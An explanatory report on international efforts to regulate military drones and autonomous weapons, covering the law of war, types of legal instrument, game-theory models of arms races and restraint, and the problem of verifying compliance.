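# International coordination on rules for military drones and AI-assisted weapons

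## Which weapons and which rules are at issue?

Military drones are uncrewed aircraft that armed forces use to watch an area, carry weapons or strike a target by crashing into it. Governments have tried to limit the spread of armed drones since the 1980s. Since 2013 they have also discussed limits on weapons in which a machine selects the target, mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty has 128 parties, regulates particular weapons through separate protocols and makes decisions by consensus. Neither effort has produced its own binding treaty. The general law of war applies to all these weapons, and much of the debate is about how far that law is enough without new rules.

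The weapons are in heavy use. In Sudan's civil war, the UN Human Rights Office confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). In the first three weeks of October, drones killed at least 306 people. UN News' *Sudan* (2026) attributes those strikes to both the army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and lists homes, markets, hospitals and power stations among the places hit. For Yemen, Xinhua's *UN voices concern over drone attacks on civilians in Yemen* (2026) quotes a UN spokesman on growing harm to civilians from drones, missiles, airstrikes and shelling combined. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) also reports use of the weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran. In Ukraine, drone attacks have left some 80,000 households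 and businesses without heat, and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has attributed most of a year's casualties to drones.

Many of the drones in these wars, probably most, are not autonomous weapons, because a person steers them and picks what they hit. Deen's article nevertheless opens by calling the drones in these wars autonomous weapons.

### Three technologies

A person flies a remotely piloted armed drone from a distance over a radio link, sees through its camera and chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In AI-assisted targeting, software finds, ranks or proposes targets, which a person then approves or rejects. The software is not a weapon, and the attack that follows may come from a drone, a crewed jet or a howitzer.

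In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, explains how autonomous weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile". The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Landmines work this way, and so do the guns that ships have carried for years to shoot down incoming missiles. A drone that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has chosen, is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

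To see the difference, suppose an army has taken over a civilian truck to move soldiers to the front, and its enemy wants to destroy the truck on the road. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, describes an attack as a sequence of actions, which soldiers call a "kill chain".

| Step | Remotely piloted armed drone | AI-assisted targeting | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the truck | The crew searches the road by camera | Software scans video and other data and flags the truck | Sensors search an area that a commander set |
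| Identify it | The crew and analysts judge what it is and who is aboard | Software proposes it as a military vehicle and ranks it; an analyst checks | Software compares its shape, heat or movement with a stored profile |
| Choose to attack it | A commander decides on this truck | A commander approves or rejects the proposal | Nobody decides on this truck; a commander decided earlier to activate the weapon against trucks of this type |
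| Look for civilians nearby | The crew watches until it fires | The commander and crew look, partly at what the software shows them | The commander makes a forecast before activation |
| Fire and guide to impact | The crew fires; the missile may home in by itself | The crew of the assigned weapon fires | Software does both |
| Call it off | The crew can, until shortly before impact | The crew can, as with any weapon it controls | A supervisor can, if the weapon has a working link and there is time |

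Whether the approval in the AI-assisted case is a judgement or a keystroke is the main controversy over such software.

The same drone can fit all three columns, depending on its software setting. Suppose it carries software that recognises trucks. With the software off, the pilot flies and aims by camera. In a second setting, the software draws a box around each truck and waits for the pilot to accept one. In a third, the drone attacks the first truck the software recognises. The airframe, camera and warhead are the same in all three cases, so someone standing beside the drone could not tell which setting was on.

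Jamming can have the same effect without anyone changing a setting. When the radio link fails, the drone does whatever its makers programmed it to do. It may turn back, or it may fly on into the truck that the pilot had already marked. Hitting that truck does not make it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person chose the target, but it becomes one if it starts to search for another truck. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) traces such shifts in real weapons, including the American Switchblade 600 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

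In U.S. Department of Defense policy, "semi-autonomous" weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) puts remotely operated armed drones in this class. The department's 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous drone weapon that lost communications would not attack targets that no authorised operator had selected. The present version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), omits this requirement. It still covers a drone that could attack such targets, because a weapon with even one autonomous mode generally needs the approval of senior officials.

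The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. This distinction can be hard to apply. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether anyone selected those targets, or whether the commander who approved the original strike is responsible for a mistake.

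### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, regulates attacks whatever the weapon and has no article on drones or algorithms. Its basic duties bind armed groups as well as states. The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC holds that the rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the protocol, including the United States.

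Distinction (Article 48) means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The truck in the example meets that test only while it serves the army, and it becomes a civilian object again once its owner has it back. Under the protocol, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that the truck is civilian.

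Proportionality (Article 51) can rule out an attack even on a lawful target. A commander may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack on a truck full of soldiers may therefore be lawful on an empty road but unlawful beside a market. Precautions (Article 57) require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

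Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party to conduct a legal review when it develops or buys a new weapon, to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says a software change that alters how a weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review. The United States has no duty under the protocol, but its own directive requires legal reviews.

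These duties fall on people, and a commander using an autonomous weapon has to meet most of them before activating it, for every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. How hard that is depends on the target. The ICRC observes that an enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, whereas a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. It finds the duties even harder to meet when the targets are people, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected within seconds, and a sensor may not distinguish a man laying down a rifle from one raising it.

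Few governments dispute that the duties of international humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) affirmed this in 2019. They disagree about whether new law is needed. Opponents of new law, Russia most consistently, argue that the existing rules apply whatever the technology, that indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, and that national reviews can catch them. Some add that a ban could outlaw weapons that would prove more accurate than a frightened soldier.

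The ICRC concedes that a rigorous weapons review should already lead to many of the limits it wants. But each state reviews its own weapons on its own reading of the law, and these readings differ on basic points. Lawyers disagree about whether an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins at activation or when a target triggers the strike, and about whether ten strikes after one activation are one attack or ten. The answer affects proportionality because at least eleven states, including the United States, Britain and France, consider the military advantage of the attack as a whole. If ten strikes count as one attack, harm that would seem excessive for destroying one truck might be judged proportionate to the combined advantage of all ten. The ICRC would permit this only where the strikes belong together, as in a concerted attack on an air-defence system.

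The ICRC therefore asks for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and scale, along with human supervision and use only where no civilians are present. Not every government shares its view that autonomous attacks on people can hardly ever be lawful in practice. Its legal point about divergent readings does not depend on that view and is the stronger part of its case. The proposal does not cover decision-support software, so these limits would not apply to AI-assisted targeting.

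### The kinds of rule

Governments that want a limit can choose among instruments of very different force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it comes into being | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or protocol | The states that join it | States negotiate a text, then each consents; in the CCW one objector can block the text | The state is legally responsible and must stop and make reparation; courts may try individuals if the act is a war crime |
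| UN General Assembly resolution | No state, as a rule: it is a recommendation | Majority vote, or two thirds on important questions | Criticism, with no legal penalty |
| Political declaration | No one in law; the governments that endorse it give their word | Each government endorses a text, which a few states may have drafted | Loss of credibility |
| Export-control arrangement | No one directly; members promise to apply shared lists and guidelines through their own licensing laws | Consensus among the members | Complaints from other members; prosecution for an exporter who breaks national law |
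| National policy | The officials and forces of the state that issues it | A decision by the government or a ministry | Internal discipline or a refused approval; other states have no claim under it |

A treaty has the most force but the narrowest reach, because it binds only the states that join it. Even within the CCW, each state chooses which protocols to accept. Willing states can also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A serious breach by one party normally lets the others suspend a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so an army must still spare hospitals even if its enemy bombs them.

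Weaker instruments can lead to stronger ones. A General Assembly resolution may open treaty negotiations, and repeated resolutions can serve as evidence that a custom is forming. Diplomats sometimes leave the choice of instrument open on purpose. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the instrument's legal status remains deliberately ambiguous. It could be any of the first three rows, though the UN secretary-general had asked for a treaty.

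National policies are the easiest rules to adopt and to undo. The best-known example is the American directive, which sets up an approval procedure for autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, though Lawfare, a legal publication, says the belief that it does is widespread. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons are exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision that would require the defence department to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

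The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase, and Tan reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level varies with the setting. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline has passed, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, and foreign governments have no say in what replaces it.

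### Why armed drones have no treaty of their own

Treaties have mostly singled out weapons for what they do to people: anti-personnel mines because they harm soldiers and civilians alike, and blinding lasers because of the injury they cause. A drone is a way of carrying a weapon, and a missile fired from one does the same damage as a missile fired from a crewed jet. The hours of video gathered before a strike may even help the crew aim accurately. Much of the anger at American drone strikes in the 2000s and 2010s concerned killings far from any recognised battlefield, where the UN Charter and human rights law apply whatever aircraft is used.

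The deaths in Sudan do not seriously weaken this reasoning. Deliberate attacks on civilians in markets and hospitals are unlawful with any weapon, so a drone treaty would add little to the prohibition, though it might limit the supply of drones.

States' interests probably hinder a ban on armed drones at least as much as legal arguments do. Dozens of states own these drones, and several earn money and influence by selling them. A ban would also be hard to draft, because a cheap attack drone can use the same motors and camera as a hobby aircraft. According to the ICRC, the most successful bans came before armies had fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers, but armies fielded armed drones long ago. Governments have mostly tried to limit transfers instead, starting with export controls originally written for missiles.

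## Why can states that would all gain from limits fail to agree on them?

Two rival states may both field autonomous weapons even when both would be better off if neither did, because neither controls what the other does. Without the weapons, both would save money and run less risk of a machine's mistake starting a war. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's own best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had acted together. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate the cases that a treaty could solve from those in which a government simply prefers to arm.

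### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state either restrains itself or arms. Each government values arming alone most (T), followed by both states restraining themselves (R), both arming (P), and restraining itself alone (S). The table uses the example values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
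| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. Arming is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore arm and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise from B to hold back does not help, because A does best by arming even if it believes the promise.

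*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, includes a scenario in which a defence minister is negotiating with a rival over strike drones that can kill without human confirmation. Mutual limits would keep the two sides roughly equal. The minister's worst outcome is to accept limits while the rival quietly speeds up, and the best is to quietly speed up while the rival accepts limits.

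### When the game repeats

Rivals set budgets and deploy weapons every year, so they rarely choose only once whether to arm. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A government has a low d if it is impatient or thinks a war may soon end the relationship. Suppose each state follows a strict form of conditional restraint, in which it holds back as long as the other does and arms for good once it sees that the other has armed.

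A state that keeps the deal gets R in every round, which adds up to R / (1 − d). A state that cheats gets T once and P ever after, or T + dP / (1 − d). Keeping the deal is at least as good if

R / (1 − d) ≥ T + dP / (1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Two governments that value next year's outcomes at least half as much as this year's can therefore both keep to limits without a court or police force to enforce them. They may still both arm, because that outcome is also stable. A state that expects its rival to arm every year gains nothing by holding back.

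The calculation assumes that each state sees cheating by the end of the round in which it happens. If cheating goes unseen for L rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them before the payoff drops to P. Keeping the deal then pays if R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L, which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.5.

| Rounds before the rival sees the cheating (L) | Lowest d at which restraint can hold |
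|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A government with a d of 0.8 would keep the deal if cheating stayed hidden for three rounds, but not if it stayed hidden for four. Such delays matter a great deal for autonomous weapons, because the forbidden feature may be a software setting that nobody can see from outside.

Detection may also depend on chance. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) proves the exact condition for sustaining restraint when a rival has a fixed chance q of noticing cheating in each round. With the payoffs used here, the condition is d ≥ 1 / (1 + q). If q is one in four, a persistent cheater escapes notice for four rounds on average, and d must be at least 0.8. The paper also proves that no other arrangement based on public signals can sustain permanent restraint below that threshold, provided the rivals cannot push a cheater's payoff below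 P. The proof assumes no false alarms, which would make restraint harder to sustain by ending some deals that both sides were keeping.

Negotiators can also change the payoffs. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) recommends splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal brings little gain and does the victim little harm. If smaller steps cut T from 5 to 4, the threshold in the simple case falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

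### Fear without temptation, and temptation without a shared gain

An arms race can be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, which goes back to a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. They all prefer the stag, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. In the arms race version, each state likes joint restraint best (R = 4), followed by arming alone (T = 3), both arming (P = 2) and holding back while the other arms (S = 0), so it would arm only out of fear that the other will.

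Suppose restraint is worth 4 to a state if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival arms, while arming is worth 3 and 2 in the same two cases. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as arming only if p is at least 2/3. A state that is only 60 per cent sure of its rival should therefore arm, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Jervis points out that voicing this doubt makes matters worse, because it gives the rival more reason to expect the state to arm and to arm first itself.

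The threshold depends heavily on S, the payoff for holding back alone. If S rises from 0 to 1, a state needs only even odds that its rival will hold back. Jervis thinks fear of being exploited is the main driver of such races, and that states which can survive a surprise can wait and see. Countries with good defences against drones are in that position, unlike those whose power stations are exposed to them.

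In deadlock the order is T > P > R > S, so a government would rather see everyone armed than no one. This may be because it has the best drone industry, has too few soldiers, or believes that these weapons kill fewer civilians. With T = 5, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, the formula for the repeated game gives a threshold of 1.5, which no d can reach. Inspectors and patience cannot help here, because there is no shared gain to secure.

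A fourth possibility is a game of Chicken, in which mutual arming is the worst outcome for both sides, perhaps because two opposing drone swarms could start a war by accident. Each side would back down if it were sure the other would arm, so each tries to look committed first. Publicly committing to a weapons programme therefore makes sense even for a government that dreads the result.

### Which game are the main powers in?

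States' conduct alone does not show why they fail to agree on limits. Dasdan cites Russia and Ukraine, which both rapidly expanded their production and use of drones while governments elsewhere discussed limits. That behaviour would result from a prisoner's dilemma, from deadlock, or from a stag hunt between states that do not trust each other.

Negotiating positions are an unreliable guide to what governments want, because governments have reasons to misstate their preferences in both directions. A government that prefers to arm can get credit for wanting limits, without giving anything up, by endorsing a treaty it expects someone else to block or by attaching a condition its rival is bound to refuse. A government that wants a deal may hide that preference. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that advocates of nuclear arms control in Washington, Beijing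 and Moscow must worry about seeming too eager, since the other side could then demand political concessions.

The disarmament talks of the 1950s show how long such a misreading can last. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, yet the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American papers to argue that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, which would make the game deadlock rather than a case of mistrust between two sides that both wanted a deal. The government did not fully release one of those papers, a June 1955 memorandum from the defence secretary to President Eisenhower, until July 1989. Nobody outside the governments concerned has comparable papers on autonomous weapons.

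Cobben and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity when they built their test. They had a language model match 604 risks involving several actors to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three games on average. Because the model was told to be inclusive, this average doesn't measure anything about the world, but it does show how easily one verbal description can fit several games when the payoffs aren't specified.

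The answer probably varies by weapon and by state. A government at war that relies on drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers is likely to be in deadlock over those drones, whatever it thinks of weapons that nobody can control. Great powers at peace plausibly face a prisoner's dilemma with a small shared gain. Weisiger, writing about nuclear weapons, observes that leaders do not see failure to agree as very harmful, since they have lived through nothing like the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders probably see failure to agree on autonomous weapons the same way. If R is only 2 instead of 3 in the first example, the threshold for d rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

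The remedy depends on which game the states are playing. Reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma also requires a way to detect cheating and a credible response to it. Deadlock ends only when something changes what a government wants. How a government acts when a rival accepts its conditions is better evidence of what it wants than its speeches are.

### Many states and the smallest useful coalition

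Suppose there are ten states. Each state that restrains itself loses 10 units of benefit but gives every state, itself included, 3 units. If k states restrain themselves, each of them ends up with 3k − 10, while each of the others gets 3k.

| States that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
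| 10 | 20 | – |

Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, gives the general rule that a coalition of m states out of n gains from restraint if m is greater than n / r. Here r is the total benefit that one state's restraint brings to all the states, divided by what that state gives up. In the example, n is 10 and r is 30 / 10 = 3, so m must exceed 3.33, which means that three states restraining themselves together would lose and at least four are needed to gain.

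Any of the four would still do better by leaving the coalition. If one leaves while the other three stay, it gets 9 instead of 2. Whatever the others do, a state loses 10 by restraining itself and gains only 3 in return. Zagare reports a related result by the political theorist Russell Hardin: in nearly all games of this kind, universal restraint would beat every other outcome in a vote. A large majority in the UN General Assembly could therefore vote for limits even if each state in that majority would prefer to be exempt from them.

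Repetition helps here too, but less when the treaty is large. If one of four members leaves, the remaining three get −1 each and have every reason to leave as well. The first to leave then drops to 0, so the threat to abandon the treaty is believable. If one of ten leaves, the other nine still get 17 each, which they would lose if they abandoned the treaty to punish the deserter. A large treaty brings its members more, but it is easier to desert unless they can punish a deserter in some other way, such as by refusing it trade or technology.

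A treaty without the great powers could still benefit its members, particularly neighbours who mainly fear one another. But the example makes such a treaty look better than it would be, because it gives every state the same numbers. Outsiders in the example get 12 from a coalition of four and give up nothing, so the treaty's success alone gives them no reason to join. They also keep their weapons, which may make restraint more dangerous for a member that faces them. If that raises what each member gives up from 10 to 13, four states no longer gain together and the treaty needs five.

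A treaty's list of members can also mislead. A state with no weapons programme gives up little by joining, and its restraint does little for anyone else. A hundred such members might improve safety less than an agreement among three great powers. A treaty among willing states might still put pressure on outsiders through public opinion or their allies, but the game leaves that effect out.

A coalition can also attract new members by sharing its gains. Zagare draws on the political scientist Norman Schofield, who showed that a coalition which already gains can offer each outsider more than it would get by staying out and still leave its own members better off, but only if members can transfer benefits freely. Zagare's example is the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where the United States and Britain agreed on a limit for battleships and then brought in Japan by letting it keep a newer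 ship and promising not to fortify some Pacific bases. At Geneva in 1927, the United States and Britain could not agree on what equality meant for smaller ships, so there was no coalition for Japan to join. On autonomous weapons, smaller states have little to offer the United States, Russia or China that would compensate them for giving up a military advantage.

### The security dilemma

Game theory models take the payoffs as given, but Jervis explains why arming can look necessary even to a government that wants no more than it has. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before 1914, for example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its imports, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

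According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it, and on whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | States that only want safety arm like aggressors, and may gain by striking first | States still alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe at once |
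| **Observers can tell them apart** | States can choose defensive weapons, and a rival's purchases give warning, but aggression may pay | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

Most armed drones are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The same aircraft can guard a border or open an invasion, and the software that lets it choose targets works equally well for both. A gun fixed to a ship to shoot down incoming missiles is much easier to recognise as a defence. This difference is a practical reason, apart from any ethical one, to write separate rules for the two. The American directive on autonomous weapons already does so by exempting supervised defences of ships and bases.

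It is harder to say whether drones favour attack or defence. Drones that find and hit anything moving near the front help the defender. Drones that reach power stations far behind the front reward whoever launches first, although Jervis defines offensive advantage in terms of taking territory, which such strikes do not do by themselves. What governments believe about the advantage may matter more than the truth. European leaders before 1914 armed and mobilised in the belief that attack had a large advantage, and trench warfare proved them wrong. A general staff that expects the first swarm to decide the next war will behave the same way, even if the swarm turns out to be easy to jam.

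### Leaders, laggards and races

So far every state has had the same payoffs, which is seldom true of rivals. Suppose one state leads in autonomous weapons and expects to stay ahead if both arm. Its payoffs might be T = 5, P = 4, R = 3 and S = 0, which make the game a deadlock for the leader. The laggard still has the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma. Compared with both arming, a mutual ban would lower the leader's payoff by 1 and raise the laggard's by 2, so the laggard could offer a concession worth 1.5 on some other issue and leave both better off by 0.5. But the concession would also give the laggard more reason to cheat, because it would reduce the laggard's payoff from the deal to 1.5 and raise the d it needs to comply from 0.5 to 0.875.

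A state with superior aircraft and tanks may instead favour a ban on autonomous drones to protect its lead, while a weaker rival may see cheap autonomous drones as its best chance to catch up. A state's technological lead therefore does not predict which side it will take in negotiations.

A race can do harm in a different way, by leading states to field weapons before they are safe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. State i beats state j with probability

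e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

The winner then uses the technology. With probability s it works, and the winner gets 1 while the loser gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity, or how much a state minds its rival winning. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster, and both states get 0.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a number m, which they call decisiveness, to measure how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state that performs better by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20. When m is low, luck plays a large part, so states gain little by cutting corners and stay careful. A high m gives them a strong reason to skip tests, and in the model risk nearly always rises with m.

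More surprisingly, the risk can rise or fall when states know each other's capability. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, which lowers the risk, but two states that learn they are level may both drop their precautions. With η at 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is above that. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and everyone knows the capabilities, the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. A gap of 0.45 then means a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 means 90 per cent.

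Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one historical case for each combination of gap and secrecy. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them fast. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The cases do not test the model, because the modellers chose them to fit it. One case also fits badly, since they use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as their example of a small gap with a capable leader, although South Africa built six bombs when the superpowers had many thousands.

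For drones, the value of η matters most. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race for a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because losing such a race is only a little worse than winning it. A better attack drone seems more like a new tank than the first atomic bomb, and its malfunctions mostly hurt people nearby. The race for better drones also has no finish line. The model fits better where governments believe that a lead in military AI as a whole would be decisive, or where a faulty system could start a war between the rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model with a more hopeful result for lagging states that are weak or only moderately hostile. These states hold back a risky technology unless they catch up with the leader.

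Openness can therefore expose cheating sooner under a treaty, by revealing whether rivals comply, but without a treaty it may speed up a close arms race by revealing what their weapons can do. Inspections that show whether a state is obeying the rules, but not how good its weapons are, would avoid much of this trade-off.

### Do states calculate like this?

One objection is that states don't rank the four outcomes as a single actor would, because ministries disagree, arms makers lobby and governments fall. Evangelista uses the 1955 talks to criticize theories that treat each superpower as one actor and overlook domestic pressure for arms. Officials in the US State and Defense departments had been recording their differences over arms control since at least December 1954. How the United States ranked the outcomes, and therefore which game it was in, depended partly on which officials prevailed.

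This weakens any prediction that assumes a state has a single set of preferences. It weakens the derivations less, because they apply to whoever is making the decision, and the numbers can include some of the politics. Suppose a government gives next year a weight of 0.95 but sees a one-in-five chance each year that a new government on either side will drop the deal. It should then act as if d were 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is high enough to sustain the deal if cheating is detected at once, but too low if cheating stays hidden for four years. Jervis makes the underlying point that leaders cannot bind their successors.

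Officials sometimes rank outcomes this way, though not always well. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares the outcomes if only Britain builds, if only Russia builds and if both build, and it recommends building, but it leaves out the outcome in which neither builds. An analysis that omits mutual restraint (R) will recommend arming almost every time, and a defence ministry makes the same mistake when it compares its own autonomous weapons only with a rival's.

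The opposite mistake, taking deadlock for a stag hunt, is at least as dangerous. British leaders made it in the 1930s when, anxious not to repeat 1914, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy.

Nobody has measured the payoffs for autonomous weapons, and Dasdan acknowledges that his own study of AI development does not measure patience or the chance of detection. The numbers can show which changes would help, such as quicker detection or a smaller reward for cheating, but not how close any real pair of states is to a deal, or that a deal is possible at all. If Evangelista is right about 1955, a perfect inspection system would not have produced a treaty, because a government whose signature was required did not want one.

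## Could anyone check that a state was keeping the rules?

Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons need verification, a way to check that other governments are keeping to the limits. Autonomy is unusually hard to check because it may be only a software setting, invisible from outside. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of scholars who favour a ban, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn that a state could secretly prepare an autonomous mode for weapons it had declared to be under human control.

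Inspectors could in principle read a weapon's control program, but few armed forces would let them. Altmann notes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that an army that allowed it could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Nuclear inspectors have had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, they used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI.

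### Seeing enough without seeing too much

A state could remove most doubts about its compliance by letting its rival's inspectors look everywhere, but states seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the inspectors would also learn what to attack and how. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state.

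In their model, state B can arm and state A wants to stop it. In each round A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, and B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. A can respond to arming with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, all of which the model treats as costly conflict. Let p be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a round, c its cost to B, and q the chance that A notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what B would gain from having the weapons, V is the value that a deal saves by avoiding conflict, and d is again the weight of the next round. B can be trusted to keep the deal if

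d[p + q(1 − p)]V ≥ dpG − c.

The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the effort succeeds and everyone sees the weapons or because A catches it first. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating.

If A's own spies and satellites make q high enough, the two states can have a "closed deal" without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open deal", in which B raises q by letting inspectors in. But inspections may also raise W, the value A would get from a conflict after seeing B's secrets. If W rises too far, A gains more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal, so B refuses inspections because it foresees this.

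Suppose d is 0.9 and the dispute is worth 1 per round, or 10 in all. Without inspections, conflict now would give A 5 and B 2 and destroy the other 3, while B would get 8 once it had the weapons. V is then 3, G is 6, and c can be 0.1. Everything from the next round onwards is worth 9 today. That must cover both what A could get by attacking next round and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming:

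dW + d[8p + 2(1 − p)] − c ≤ 9.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in a round (p) | Lowest q that deters it | Highest W the deal can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 5.7 |

The middle column assumes that inspections reveal nothing that B needs to keep secret. If they do, the requirement is stricter. As cheating becomes quicker, A has to see more and B can safely show less, and changing a software setting is about the quickest way to cheat. A small G would help, however, because a state has little reason to cheat if it would gain little from the weapon.

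In the model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The difficulty of reaching a deal therefore depends on what else inspectors would see. They can check a ban on producing bomb fuel by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning the fuel into bombs.

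### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

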